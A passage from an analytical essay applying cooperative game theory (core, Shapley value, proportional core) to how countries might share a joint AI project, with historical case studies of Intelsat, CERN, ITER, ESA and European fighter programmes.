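More participants therefore make the core of such a market smaller without emptying it. This leaves the partners less to argue about, but it doesn't make the result fair, because the market outcome depends on what everyone owned at the start. If the talent countries had also started with half the computing time, the chip countries would get 25 each and the talent countries 75 each. A country with neither chips nor engineers would get nothing, however many others joined.

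Aumann also warned that his model doesn't suit a market with individually important traders, and gave General Motors as an example. The market for advanced AI has several such participants.

### Ten data centres and eleven research teams

The core can also change abruptly in a large market. Suppose there are ten owners of computing power and eleven research teams, and each owner can pair with one team to produce one unit of value, which leaves one team without a partner. If any team received a positive amount, the other twenty participants would share less than 10, though they could form ten pairs and produce 10 on their own. So in the core every team gets nothing and every owner gets 1. If two more owners arrived, the teams would get everything.

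Liggett, Lippman and Rumelt (2005), in *The Asympotic Shapley Value for a Simple Market Game*, call such a reversal preposterous when there are a million sellers. They prefer the Shapley value, which changes gradually. With ten owners and eleven teams, it gives the owners about 6 of the 10 units and the teams about 4. Their formula gives these results for larger markets:

| Owners | Teams | Each owner's core payment | Each owner's Shapley value | Each team's Shapley value |
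|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 110 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

As the market grows, the Shapley value approaches an equal split if the teams outnumber the owners by one, but it approaches the core if they outnumber the owners by 10%. Shapley and Shubik found both limits in 1969. *The Equilibrium-Value Convergence for the Multiple-Partners Game* (Luo, Pérez-Castrillo and Sun, 2023) extended the second result to markets where participants differ and can have several partners each. When such a market grows by replication, its Shapley value approaches a competitive outcome, which is stable. The dispute between the first two views on division therefore matters less in large markets of this kind.

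With ten owners and eleven teams, the dispute remains, but the incentive to leave is weak. Under the Shapley value, the owners and ten of the teams could gain about 0.36 in total by excluding the eleventh, or less than 0.02 each. A small cost of reorganising would be enough to stop them. The teams could also form a union, which would be indispensable, like the merged data centre owners in Example 3, and the core would then allow it anything from 0 to 10.

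### When everyone shares the same objective

Computing time is a private good, because when one partner uses an hour, the others can't, but an AI's objective is closer to a public good, because adding another principal doesn't leave less of it for the rest.

Foley (1970) extended the core to public goods in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods*. A coalition that leaves can enjoy only the public goods it pays for itself. The counterpart of a market outcome is a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each person has a personal price for the public good and everyone wants the same amount of it at those prices.

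Suppose y units of safety research cost y and give each partner a benefit of 2√y. A group of s partners does best by buying s² units, for a net gain of s². A hundred partners therefore gain 10,000 together, compared with 1 for a partner acting alone.

In the Lindahl equilibrium for a hundred partners, each pays 100 and gains a net 100. But the project would also be stable if fifty partners paid 150 each and the other fifty paid 50 each. The first fifty would each gain a net 50, which is exactly what they could get by leaving together. The same kind of unequal split is stable for any even number of partners, so adding more partners doesn't rule it out.

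Conley (1992), in *Convergence Theorems on the Core of a Public Goods Economy*, attributes the difference to increasing returns to coalition size. Each member benefits from everything the group buys, so a small group that leaves loses far more than it would in a market for private goods. It therefore can't use the threat of leaving to correct an unequal split of the costs.

Conley proved that the core does shrink to the Lindahl outcomes if people eventually have little use for more of the public good. Suppose each partner values each of the first 100 units of research at 0.1 and has no use for more. The research costs 100 and is worth 10 to each partner, so at most ten partners could be paying the full 10, with the others paying nothing. Ten is half of a group of twenty but only 1% of a group of a thousand. The core also shrinks if an extra unit always keeps at least some minimum value, but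 Conley found that neither condition usually holds.

So having more participants can make a project built around a public good easier to hold together, though it doesn't ensure that they share the cost fairly. This assumes that departing members can't keep using the others' research, as they could in Example 4, and that everyone wants the good. An objective that some principals welcome and others hate needs a different analysis.

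### Giving each group its proportional share

Suppose 60% of a society wants an AI to spend all its time on medicine and 40% wants it to spend all its time on crops. Each person's utility is the share of the AI's time that goes to their preferred use. A majority vote gives all of the AI's time to medicine, and so does maximizing the sum of everyone's utilities, weighted equally.

The proportional core lets a fraction of the people direct only that fraction of the resources. If there are n people, a group S blocks a policy p if there is another policy q such that

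(|S|/n) × Uᵢ(q) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every member i of S,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. The medicine group can secure 0.6 for its members by devoting its 60% to medicine, and the crops group can secure 0.4 in the same way. Only one policy gives both groups that much.

| Rule | Medicine | Crops |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Equal-weighted sum | 100% | 0% |
| Maximise the lowest utility | 50% | 50% |
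| Proportional core | 60% | 40% |

The rule doesn't always divide the AI's time between the factions. If everyone valued work on clean water 0.8 times as much as their favourite use, they would all prefer an AI that worked only on clean water over the 60–40 division, and no group could do better with its own share.

For any number of people, a policy in the proportional core always exists if the AI can divide its time or choose at random between options. One way to find such a policy is to maximise the product of everyone's utilities, known as Nash welfare. At the maximum p, a small move towards any other policy q can't raise the product, so the ratios Uᵢ(q)/Uᵢ(p) sum to at most n across all n people. A blocking group S would break this limit, because each member would need a ratio of at least n/|S|, and one of them a higher ratio, so the group's ratios alone would sum to more than n.

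Maximising the product also avoids weighted sums' problem of scale, because inflating one person's utilities multiplies the product by the same factor for every policy. The partners still have to agree on what counts as zero utility.

Some people may care about having a say as well as about results. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defines a procedural core, in which a group objects if its proportional share could give its members better representation in the decisions. It shows that the policy with the highest Nash welfare can fail this test. An AI that worked only on clean water might also fail it, because it would never pick either group's first choice.

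The proportional core is a standard of fairness more than a forecast of who will leave. A group with 40% of the people may own almost none of the chips, and if so, it couldn't take 40% of the AI with it. Conversely, A in Example 1 is one of three principals but can earn 40% of the project's value alone, so it may reject a rule that entitles it to direct only a third of the resources.

### From city budgets to language models

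Researchers first developed these ideas for public spending and elections. In 2016, Brandon Fain, Ashish Goel and Kamesh Munagala applied the core to participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. For a broad class of preferences, they gave an efficient way to calculate a Lindahl equilibrium, which is in the core, and tested the method on real votes.

Committees are harder because each candidate is either elected or not. A committee is core-stable if no group of voters could use its proportional share of the seats to elect a set of candidates that every member of the group prefers to that committee. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) reports Peters's result that, when voters approve or disapprove of each candidate, a rule called Proportional Approval Voting produces core-stable committees of up to eight members.

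With more general preferences, a stable committee may not exist. Zhihao Jiang, Munagala and Kangning Wang proved in 2020 that an approximately stable one always does, but the approximation is loose. Normally, 1% of voters could claim one seat out of a hundred. Under their guarantee, a group might need 32% of the voters to be sure that it has no unmet claim to a seat, which is too weak to reassure most minorities.

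*On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* also describes uses of core stability in federated learning, where several data holders, such as hospitals, train one model while keeping their own data. In 2022, Bhaskar Ray Chaudhury and co-authors proposed CoreFed, a method that uses the proportional test. It finds a core-stable model when the data holders' loss functions (their measures of error) are convex, and an approximately stable one for some neural networks. In their experiments, CoreFed did better on the stability test than ordinary federated averaging, with similar accuracy.

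Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, applied the proportional core to text written by language models. They represent each person by a model prompted with that person's opinion, and measure the person's utility from a statement by how likely that model would be to write it. They list the possible statements and compute the lottery over them with the highest Nash welfare. They then convert the lottery into a probability for each next word or part of a word, so that a model writing one piece at a time produces each statement with the probability the lottery assigns it.

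To test the method, Blair and Larson used artificial preferences and a very small language, with three choices at each of four steps. They gave each coalition its proportional share of the probability and calculated how much it could improve its members' results. No coalition could improve on the Nash lottery, however polarised the preferences were. When the statement with the highest total utility was always chosen, coalitions could improve their members' results substantially, especially when preferences were polarised.

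With real text, the number of possible statements grows exponentially with length. Blair and Larson suggest choosing whole blocks of text at a time, but the guarantee covers only the statements on the shortened list, which may leave out the ones everybody likes best. The utilities are also doubtful, because in data from 42 people who had written about abortion, the models' likelihoods correlated only weakly with people's own ratings of statements.

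A lottery also does little for the losing side once the AI has drawn a statement. When Blair and Larson need a single statement, they look for the one that leaves the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible, but they can't guarantee that it is in the core. They recommend treating the output as material for discussion rather than a binding decision. That seems right for now, especially for an AI's basic objective, which would be much harder to revise than a statement.

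### Whether billions of people can block anything

The theorems about large markets assume that any group can organise for free. The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew attention in 1974 to "the various barriers on coalition formation existing in society", in a passage quoted in HET Website's *The Continuum Economy*. Even low barriers can matter. In the market for computing and engineering time, suppose chip countries get 40 each and talent countries 60. The coalition most profitable for its members has three chip countries and two talent countries, and each of the five can gain just under 1. If organising costs each member 1, every division from 40–60 to 60–40 is stable, even with millions of countries.

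That coalition needs only five members, but a group that opposes a shared objective may need far more. Suppose the AI serves eight billion people and spends 90% of its time on medicine and 10% on crops. A group that prefers crops can do better with its proportional share of the AI only if it has more than 800 million members. They would have to find each other, agree on a plan and have a way to claim their share. They would probably need governments, political parties or companies to organise them.

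Before such a group forms, the AI's designers can write proportional shares into the objective and use a computer to look for groups that would have a valid complaint. But they would need to know what people want, and people might exaggerate their differences to gain a larger share.

Relying on governments to speak for their citizens is simpler, but it can destroy proportionality. Suppose 60% of the people in every country prefer medicine and 40% prefer crops. If each government reports only its majority's preference, they all ask for medicine. A policy of 100% medicine then satisfies the proportional core among governments, but the 3.2 billion people who prefer crops get nothing they asked for.

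## Why members leave or stay in international technology projects

Governments have shared expensive machines since the 1950s, and a few have withdrawn. If the core predicts what partners do, members should leave when a project gives them less than they could get elsewhere and stay when it gives them more. Six projects in satellites, particle physics, fusion, space and fighter aircraft allow a rough test of this.

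### Intelsat

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the US could have built one alone. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, ordered the first satellite before the countries had reached an agreement. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but realised their technology wasn't good enough, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

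Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which at first meant its international telephone traffic. This gave the US 60.1% of the votes, with a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the support of the US and of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. But on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, and the US could then go ahead with the support of just those three countries.

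The US was a veto player, while the Europeans could jointly veto decisions on some important matters and could only delay them on others. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The US accepted these limits because it wanted to win over developing countries in the Cold War, and imposing a network on them would have made that harder. It also needed other countries' consent to reserve radio frequencies and build ground stations. Its standalone value was therefore lower than its technical lead suggested.

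The 1964 agreement was temporary, and everyone expected the American lead to shrink. The permanent terms took effect in 1973. They capped the US at 40% of the votes, began moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and included a procedure for setting up separate systems. This fits the theory, since the allies gained influence as their alternatives improved. However, the US had promised a renegotiation in 1964 to get a quick deal, so part of the change was due to that promise.

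Intelsat's members later kept their seats but bought capacity elsewhere, from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The core does not account for this kind of exit. Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices there, and its rules against price discrimination required the same cuts for poor countries. Rich members lost interest in the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

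### CERN

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases contributions on national income but gives every member country one vote. It also rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

According to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*, Germany pays 20.4% of the 2026 total and Estonia pays 0.17%. A budget needs the approval of two thirds of the members voting. With the 2026 shares, seventeen countries that together pay less than 23% could pass a budget against the votes of the eight that pay the rest.

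Even so, the large countries would gain little by leaving, because an accelerator costs much the same however many countries use it. Germany, Britain, France and Italy pay 58% of the total, and if they built their own laboratory of the same size, they would have to pay the other 42% too. An accelerator is therefore close to a public good, for which a wide range of cost shares can be stable.

The countries that left were not the largest payers. CERN's *Our Member States* lists two departures, Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain later. Spain joined in 1961 and soon asked for discounts. CERN's *Spain quits* records that its contributions fell by 50% in 1964, 35% in 1965 and 20% in 1966. In September 1966 the government asked for a further cut of 35% from 1967 onwards, and CERN's finance committee refused. Spain formally withdrew on 31 December 1968 but confirmed this only in a letter of June 1969.

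A permanent discount for Spain would have encouraged other members to ask for one, which helps explain the refusal. If Spanish scientists added little to CERN's costs, though, the other members would have been better off with Spain paying 65% of its normal share than paying nothing. A contribution formula spares members from bargaining over each country's alternatives, but a country may leave if the formula sets its contribution too high.

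Spain applied to rejoin CERN in 1982. It had left because it couldn't afford its share of a growing budget, but by 1982 the budget was flat after inflation, according to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982). Spain became a member again in 1983.

Austria came close to leaving CERN in 2009. Its membership cost about €16 million a year, roughly 2% of CERN's budget but 70% of what Austria spent on international cooperation in the natural sciences. Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009) reports that the science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced on 7 May that he wanted to spend the money instead on research grants and membership of five smaller consortia, including an X-ray laser in Hamburg and the European Southern Observatory.

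CERN Bulletin's *The voice of Austrians at CERN* reports that more than 30,000 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a petition against Austria's plan to leave CERN. On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, said that ministers from his party would not vote to withdraw. Leaving required a unanimous cabinet vote, so Austria stayed. Neither CERN's terms nor Austria's alternatives had changed in the 11 days before his statement. A veto inside the Austrian government decided the outcome, and it favoured CERN because membership would continue unless the ministers agreed to end it.

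CERN's founding convention makes leaving slow rather than expensive. According to the text in LawReader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, a member gives written notice and leaves at the end of the following financial year, which can take almost two years. Countries that join late must also pay towards equipment the others have already bought, so a country can't avoid its whole share by waiting until the machine is built.

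### ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, grew out of a US–Soviet summit in 1985. AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) reports that the United States left in 1998, during the design phase, over projected costs and project management. According to VOA, Congress had ordered the withdrawal because it considered the $10 billion design too expensive.

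After the US left, the remaining members carried on and redesigned the reactor to cost half as much. Bush (2003) announced the American return on 30 January 2003 in *Statement on Joining the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor Collaboration*. The US thus rejoined a cheaper project after its former partners had done the redesign. A member thinking of leaving a joint AI could conclude that leaving sometimes improves the terms on offer.

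The members then split three to three over the choice of site for 18 months. Europe proposed Cadarache in France, and Japan proposed Rokkasho. Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) reports that China and Russia supported Cadarache, while South Korea and the US supported Rokkasho.

According to ITER's own history of the decision, the European side suggested in November 2004 that it could build the reactor with China and Russia alone, which was "part threat, part actual prospect". Of these cases, this comes closest to a coalition openly threatening to block. Under the cost shares agreed the following year, those three would have paid 70% of the construction cost and needed to find the other 30%.

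Side payments ended the dispute. Japan and the European Union's *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005) set out these terms:

- The host would pay 50% of the construction cost and the non-host 10%, like the other members.
- The non-host would nevertheless supply 20% of the components and 20% of the staff.
- The host would support a candidate from the non-host for Director-General.
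- Each side would put €339 million into fusion research on the non-host's territory.
- The host would back the non-host as the site of the demonstration reactor planned to follow ITER, if countries built it together.

The terms are dated 5 May 2005, almost eight weeks before the members chose Cadarache on 28 June, and they refer throughout to "the Host" and "the non-Host" without naming either. Each side therefore had some reason to make both roles acceptable, as when one child cuts a cake and another chooses. The effect may have been weak if the negotiators already expected Japan to give way. But the deal shows that partners can share the benefits of a project that only one of them can host.

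ITER's cost shares changed when India joined in December 2005, because 50% from Europe and 10% from each of six others would have made 110%. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) describes the solution, in which Europe pays 5/11 and each of the others pays 1/11. The members can raise the extra tenth later if they all agree. ITER now gives the shares as 45.6% for Europe and 9.1% each for China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. During operation, Europe is due to pay 34%, Japan and the United States 13% each, and the other four 10% each.

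Voting power is close to these cost shares. During construction, Europe has three votes and the other six members have one each. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs six of the nine votes, so the other six could outvote Europe if they all agreed. Under these rules, the Shapley–Shubik index is 42.9% for Europe and 9.5% for each other member. Some decisions require unanimity.

The way members contribute also helps keep them in ITER. About nine tenths of their contributions are finished components, systems or buildings, and every member gets all the scientific results. In September 2026, Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia still had a role in ITER despite EU sanctions. Russia's contributions include a large ring-shaped magnet and devices for heating the fusion fuel, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման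 նախագծում* (2026), an Armenian version of the same story. It adds that ITER's rules don't let the other members expel one. At CERN, by contrast, two thirds of the members can remove a country that fails to meet its obligations.

The United States has stayed through large overruns. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) gives the original estimate as $10 billion, with the first experiments in 2020. The current plan costs $10.4 billion more and reaches full operation in 2039. By the end of 2023, the US had contributed over $2.9 billion. When it left in 1998, it gave up a place in a design project, but now it would also give up the use of hardware it has paid for. But its alternatives have improved, since 25 of at least 45 private fusion companies are American. If one of them produces useful power before ITER does, Congress will have a stronger reason to leave than it had in 1998.

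Britain took part in ITER through Euratom, the European nuclear community, and stopped when it left Euratom after Brexit. In 2023 it decided not to seek a new agreement with Euratom. Its departure had little to do with how ITER's benefits were divided. Switzerland also lost its place after 2020, when talks on a new Euratom agreement failed, and regained it in 2026.

### Contracts that follow contributions

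The European Space Agency (ESA), which ten countries founded in 1975, aims to give each member a return on its money by placing contracts there roughly in proportion to its contribution. It divides a country's share of contracts by its share of funding and tries to keep the ratio close to one. Members pay for the science programme according to national income, but they can choose how much to put into most other programmes, including rockets.

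Awarding contracts to members in proportion to their contributions makes membership easier to defend at home, though a country gains less than €100 million from a €100 million contract, because the engineers who carry it out could have done other work. The rule can also raise costs by awarding work based on a company's location. Intelsat gave members contracts in proportion to their investment only if their companies were competitive on price and quality. For ITER, American law requires the US share of high-technology components to be at least proportional to the US contribution.

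No full member has left ESA, and Britain remained in it after leaving the European Union. The contract rule may explain this, but so may members' freedom not to pay for many programmes they don't want. A shared AI project could offer the same freedom by having all members pay for the base model but letting them opt out of particular applications.

The rule is based on money, however, and some work is worth more than its price. The company that leads the design of an aircraft gains skills that a landing gear supplier does not. Disputes over that kind of work twice split France from its partners in a European fighter project.

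### Two European fighters

In the early 1980s Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain planned a common fighter. France wanted a lighter aircraft that could fly from its carriers, and it wanted the French manufacturer Dassault to lead the design. The others wanted a heavier aircraft built mainly for air combat. In August 1985 Britain, West Germany and Italy agreed to go ahead without France, and Spain joined them a month later. The four countries initially divided the work on what became the Eurofighter in line with their planned orders, with 33% each for Britain and West Germany, 21% for Italy and 13% for Spain.

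France had a real alternative because Dassault was already building a demonstrator for its own fighter, the Rafale, which flew in July 1986. The theory fits this case well, although it is hard to say which side left. France gave up the joint aircraft, but the other four countries also formed a coalition, expecting to do better without French demands.

France and Germany tried again in 2017 with the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a fighter linked to supporting drones by a secure network called the combat cloud. In 2019 Dassault took the lead on the fighter, and Airbus took the drones and the cloud. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* reports that the companies fell out over management, the division of work and intellectual property. After Spain joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries, while Dassault insisted on effective control of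 the fighter. Portal Obronny's *Koniec programu FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale* reports that Dassault wanted 80% of the project and the German side wanted equal shares, but the 80% figure needs better confirmation.

The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany needed neither capability and questioned whether a new crewed fighter still made sense. In June 2026 he and President Emmanuel Macron agreed to scrap the joint fighter.

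France now plans a national aircraft, due to fly conventional missions in 2040. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, says the company and its French partners could develop it for "well below" €50 billion (Defense News, *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*, 2026).

Of all the cases, this estimate comes closest to a published standalone value. FCAS was a €100 billion project, so an equal third would have cost France about €33 billion. That money would also have covered drones and the combat cloud, whereas Trappier was speaking only of a fighter, so the two figures don't show that France will save money. The estimate also comes from the company that would receive the work.

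Germany's alternatives are less certain. As of November 2026 it was considering joining the Global Combat Air Programme, a fighter project of Britain, Italy and Japan, but those countries would have to agree and might have to reopen contracts that took years to negotiate. Germany could also back a new European project led by Airbus. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027. He says the companies, not the governments, were responsible for the collapse, although the governments had set the conflicting requirements.

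The partners intend to keep working together on the combat cloud. A common communication standard is useful even between different aircraft, so they can share it without agreeing on who controls the fighter.

### What explains the departures

| Case | Sharing rule | Dispute | Outside option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–2001 | Investment and votes by use | American control | Weak for Europe at first, stronger later | New terms in 1973, separate systems, privatisation |
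| CERN and Spain, 1960s | Cost by national income | Size of the contribution | Save the money | Spain left and returned in 1983 |
| CERN and Austria, 2009 | Cost by national income | National research budget | Five smaller projects and grants | Austria stayed |
| ITER and the US, 1998 | Joint design work | Projected cost and management | National fusion research | The US left and returned in 2003 |
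| ITER's site, 2003–2005 | 50% for the host, 10% for each other member | Cadarache or Rokkasho | Europe could try to build with China and Russia | Japan accepted compensation |
| ESA, since 1975 | Contracts follow contributions | Fair return against efficiency | National programmes or other partners | No full member has left |
| Eurofighter, 1985 | Work by planned orders | Type of aircraft and design leadership | France could build the Rafale | France built its own |
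| FCAS, 2017–2026 | Companies lead different parts | Control, work shares and requirements | A French fighter, other partners for Germany | The joint fighter ended and work on the cloud continues |

Cost was the main reason Spain left CERN, Austria tried to leave CERN, and the US first left ITER. None of these countries planned to build a rival machine. They compared the price of membership with other uses of the money, so their standalone value was the benefit they expected from spending it elsewhere. Spain rejoined after CERN's budget stopped growing, and the US rejoined after ITER's projected cost halved, which is fairly good evidence that the terms of membership mattered.

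Control of design explains the two fighter disputes better. France needed an aircraft its navy could use and a leading role for Dassault more than it needed a larger payment. Partners could have paid for French support only if France had been willing to buy or lease something else for its carriers and nuclear forces. In game theory terms, utility was not transferable, because no payment from Germany would have made a land-based fighter meet those needs.

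Prestige and domestic politics affected several outcomes. Intelsat was a chance for the US to score a success in the space race. Hahn wanted to renew the "sparkle" of Austrian science, but his coalition partner stopped him. Angela Merkel launched FCAS with Macron, but Merz, a later chancellor, doubted the need for its central aircraft. British voters chose Brexit in a referendum that was not about fusion. Calculating a single standalone value for "Britain" or "Austria" leaves out disagreements within the country about what it wants, and the possibility that the people deciding will leave office before the project is finished.

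These cases don't test the theory, because we could always say afterwards that control was worth more to France than the joint aircraft, or that staying was worth less to Spain than its contribution. A proper test of the core requires estimating both values before the decision and then checking whether the member left. No such estimates exist for these cases, and we never observe what a departing country would have received if it had stayed.

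The core's most distinctive prediction is about groups. A rule that simply gave each country as much as it could get alone would explain Spain and Austria just as well. Only the European threat over ITER's site and the four countries that went ahead with the Eurofighter involve a group with its own plan. The ITER threat led to a better offer and everyone stayed, as the theory would predict, but personal contacts and a deadline before a G8 summit also contributed.

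The sample, eight episodes in six projects, is also too small to separate the effects of price, control and politics. Each project is well known partly because it lasted a long time or failed publicly, while consortia that never formed leave much less evidence. Canada took part in the negotiations on building ITER and withdrew in December 2003, before there was an agreement. A list of members and leavers would not include it, though its decision may be as informative as Spain's.

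### What carries over to AI

A shared AI project could easily use side payments like those that settled the ITER dispute. Only one country can host the main data centre, but others can receive supply contracts, senior posts, research laboratories or a promise of the next site. It would help to agree on the compensation before choosing the host.

The fighter disputes suggest that partners could also fight over the AI's objective, since it too is a single design serving partners with different needs. If they had separately tuned copies, they could still fight over the base model, much as Dassault and Airbus fought over the fighter after dividing the rest. Private companies have most of the skills in AI, so a joint project would probably have to satisfy them as well as their governments, which would make it more like FCAS than CERN.

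Intelsat is a less reliable guide to bargaining between the US and its allies, even though the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal is named after it. Forethought notes that the US depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. Allies can therefore ask for more, which may slow the talks. Under Intelsat, the US also agreed to give up votes later because everyone expected its lead to shrink. If it expects AI to increase its lead, it has less reason to make that promise.

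AI development moves much faster than these projects did. Intelsat's founders needed two years to set up the organisation, and ITER's members took 18 months to choose a site. At the growth rates that Abecassis and colleagues assume, the cost of a leading training run rises almost sixfold in two years. A notice period like CERN's could keep a departing member's resources in the project for most of that time, but it would also give that member many more months to learn from its partners.

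How much a member can still learn after leaving depends on how secret the project is. CERN publishes its results, so a country that leaves can still read them, though it loses its seat and some access. A joint AI project would probably keep its weights and training methods secret, which makes membership more valuable and a hostile departure more dangerous. Joint work can also improve a partner's alternatives to staying, as FCAS shows. General Jérôme Bellanger, head of the French air force, said that the years of work on stealth, drones and the combat cloud "haven't been wasted" and would feed into the national fighter. Engineers returning from a joint AI project would also bring knowledge home, even if the weights stayed behind.

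The most durable projects here kept themselves separate from military work. CERN's convention bans it, ITER's agreement limits the project to peaceful purposes, and armed forces built their own satellite systems alongside Intelsat. The joint fighter projects couldn't do this, because their whole purpose was military. Two broken fighter projects don't prove that military value breaks up consortia, and the Eurofighter itself survived France's exit. A ban on military use of a jointly controlled AI would be much harder to check than CERN's, because the same general model could help with medicine, cyberattacks and weapons design.

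Spain stayed out of CERN for about 14 years and the US stayed out of ITER for more than four, and both were able to rejoin. Their partners could also wait safely, because neither country was using the time to gain power over them. In a fast-moving AI project, a country that left for budget reasons might find on its return that its old partners no longer needed it, and a country that left to build a stronger system might have no reason to return.
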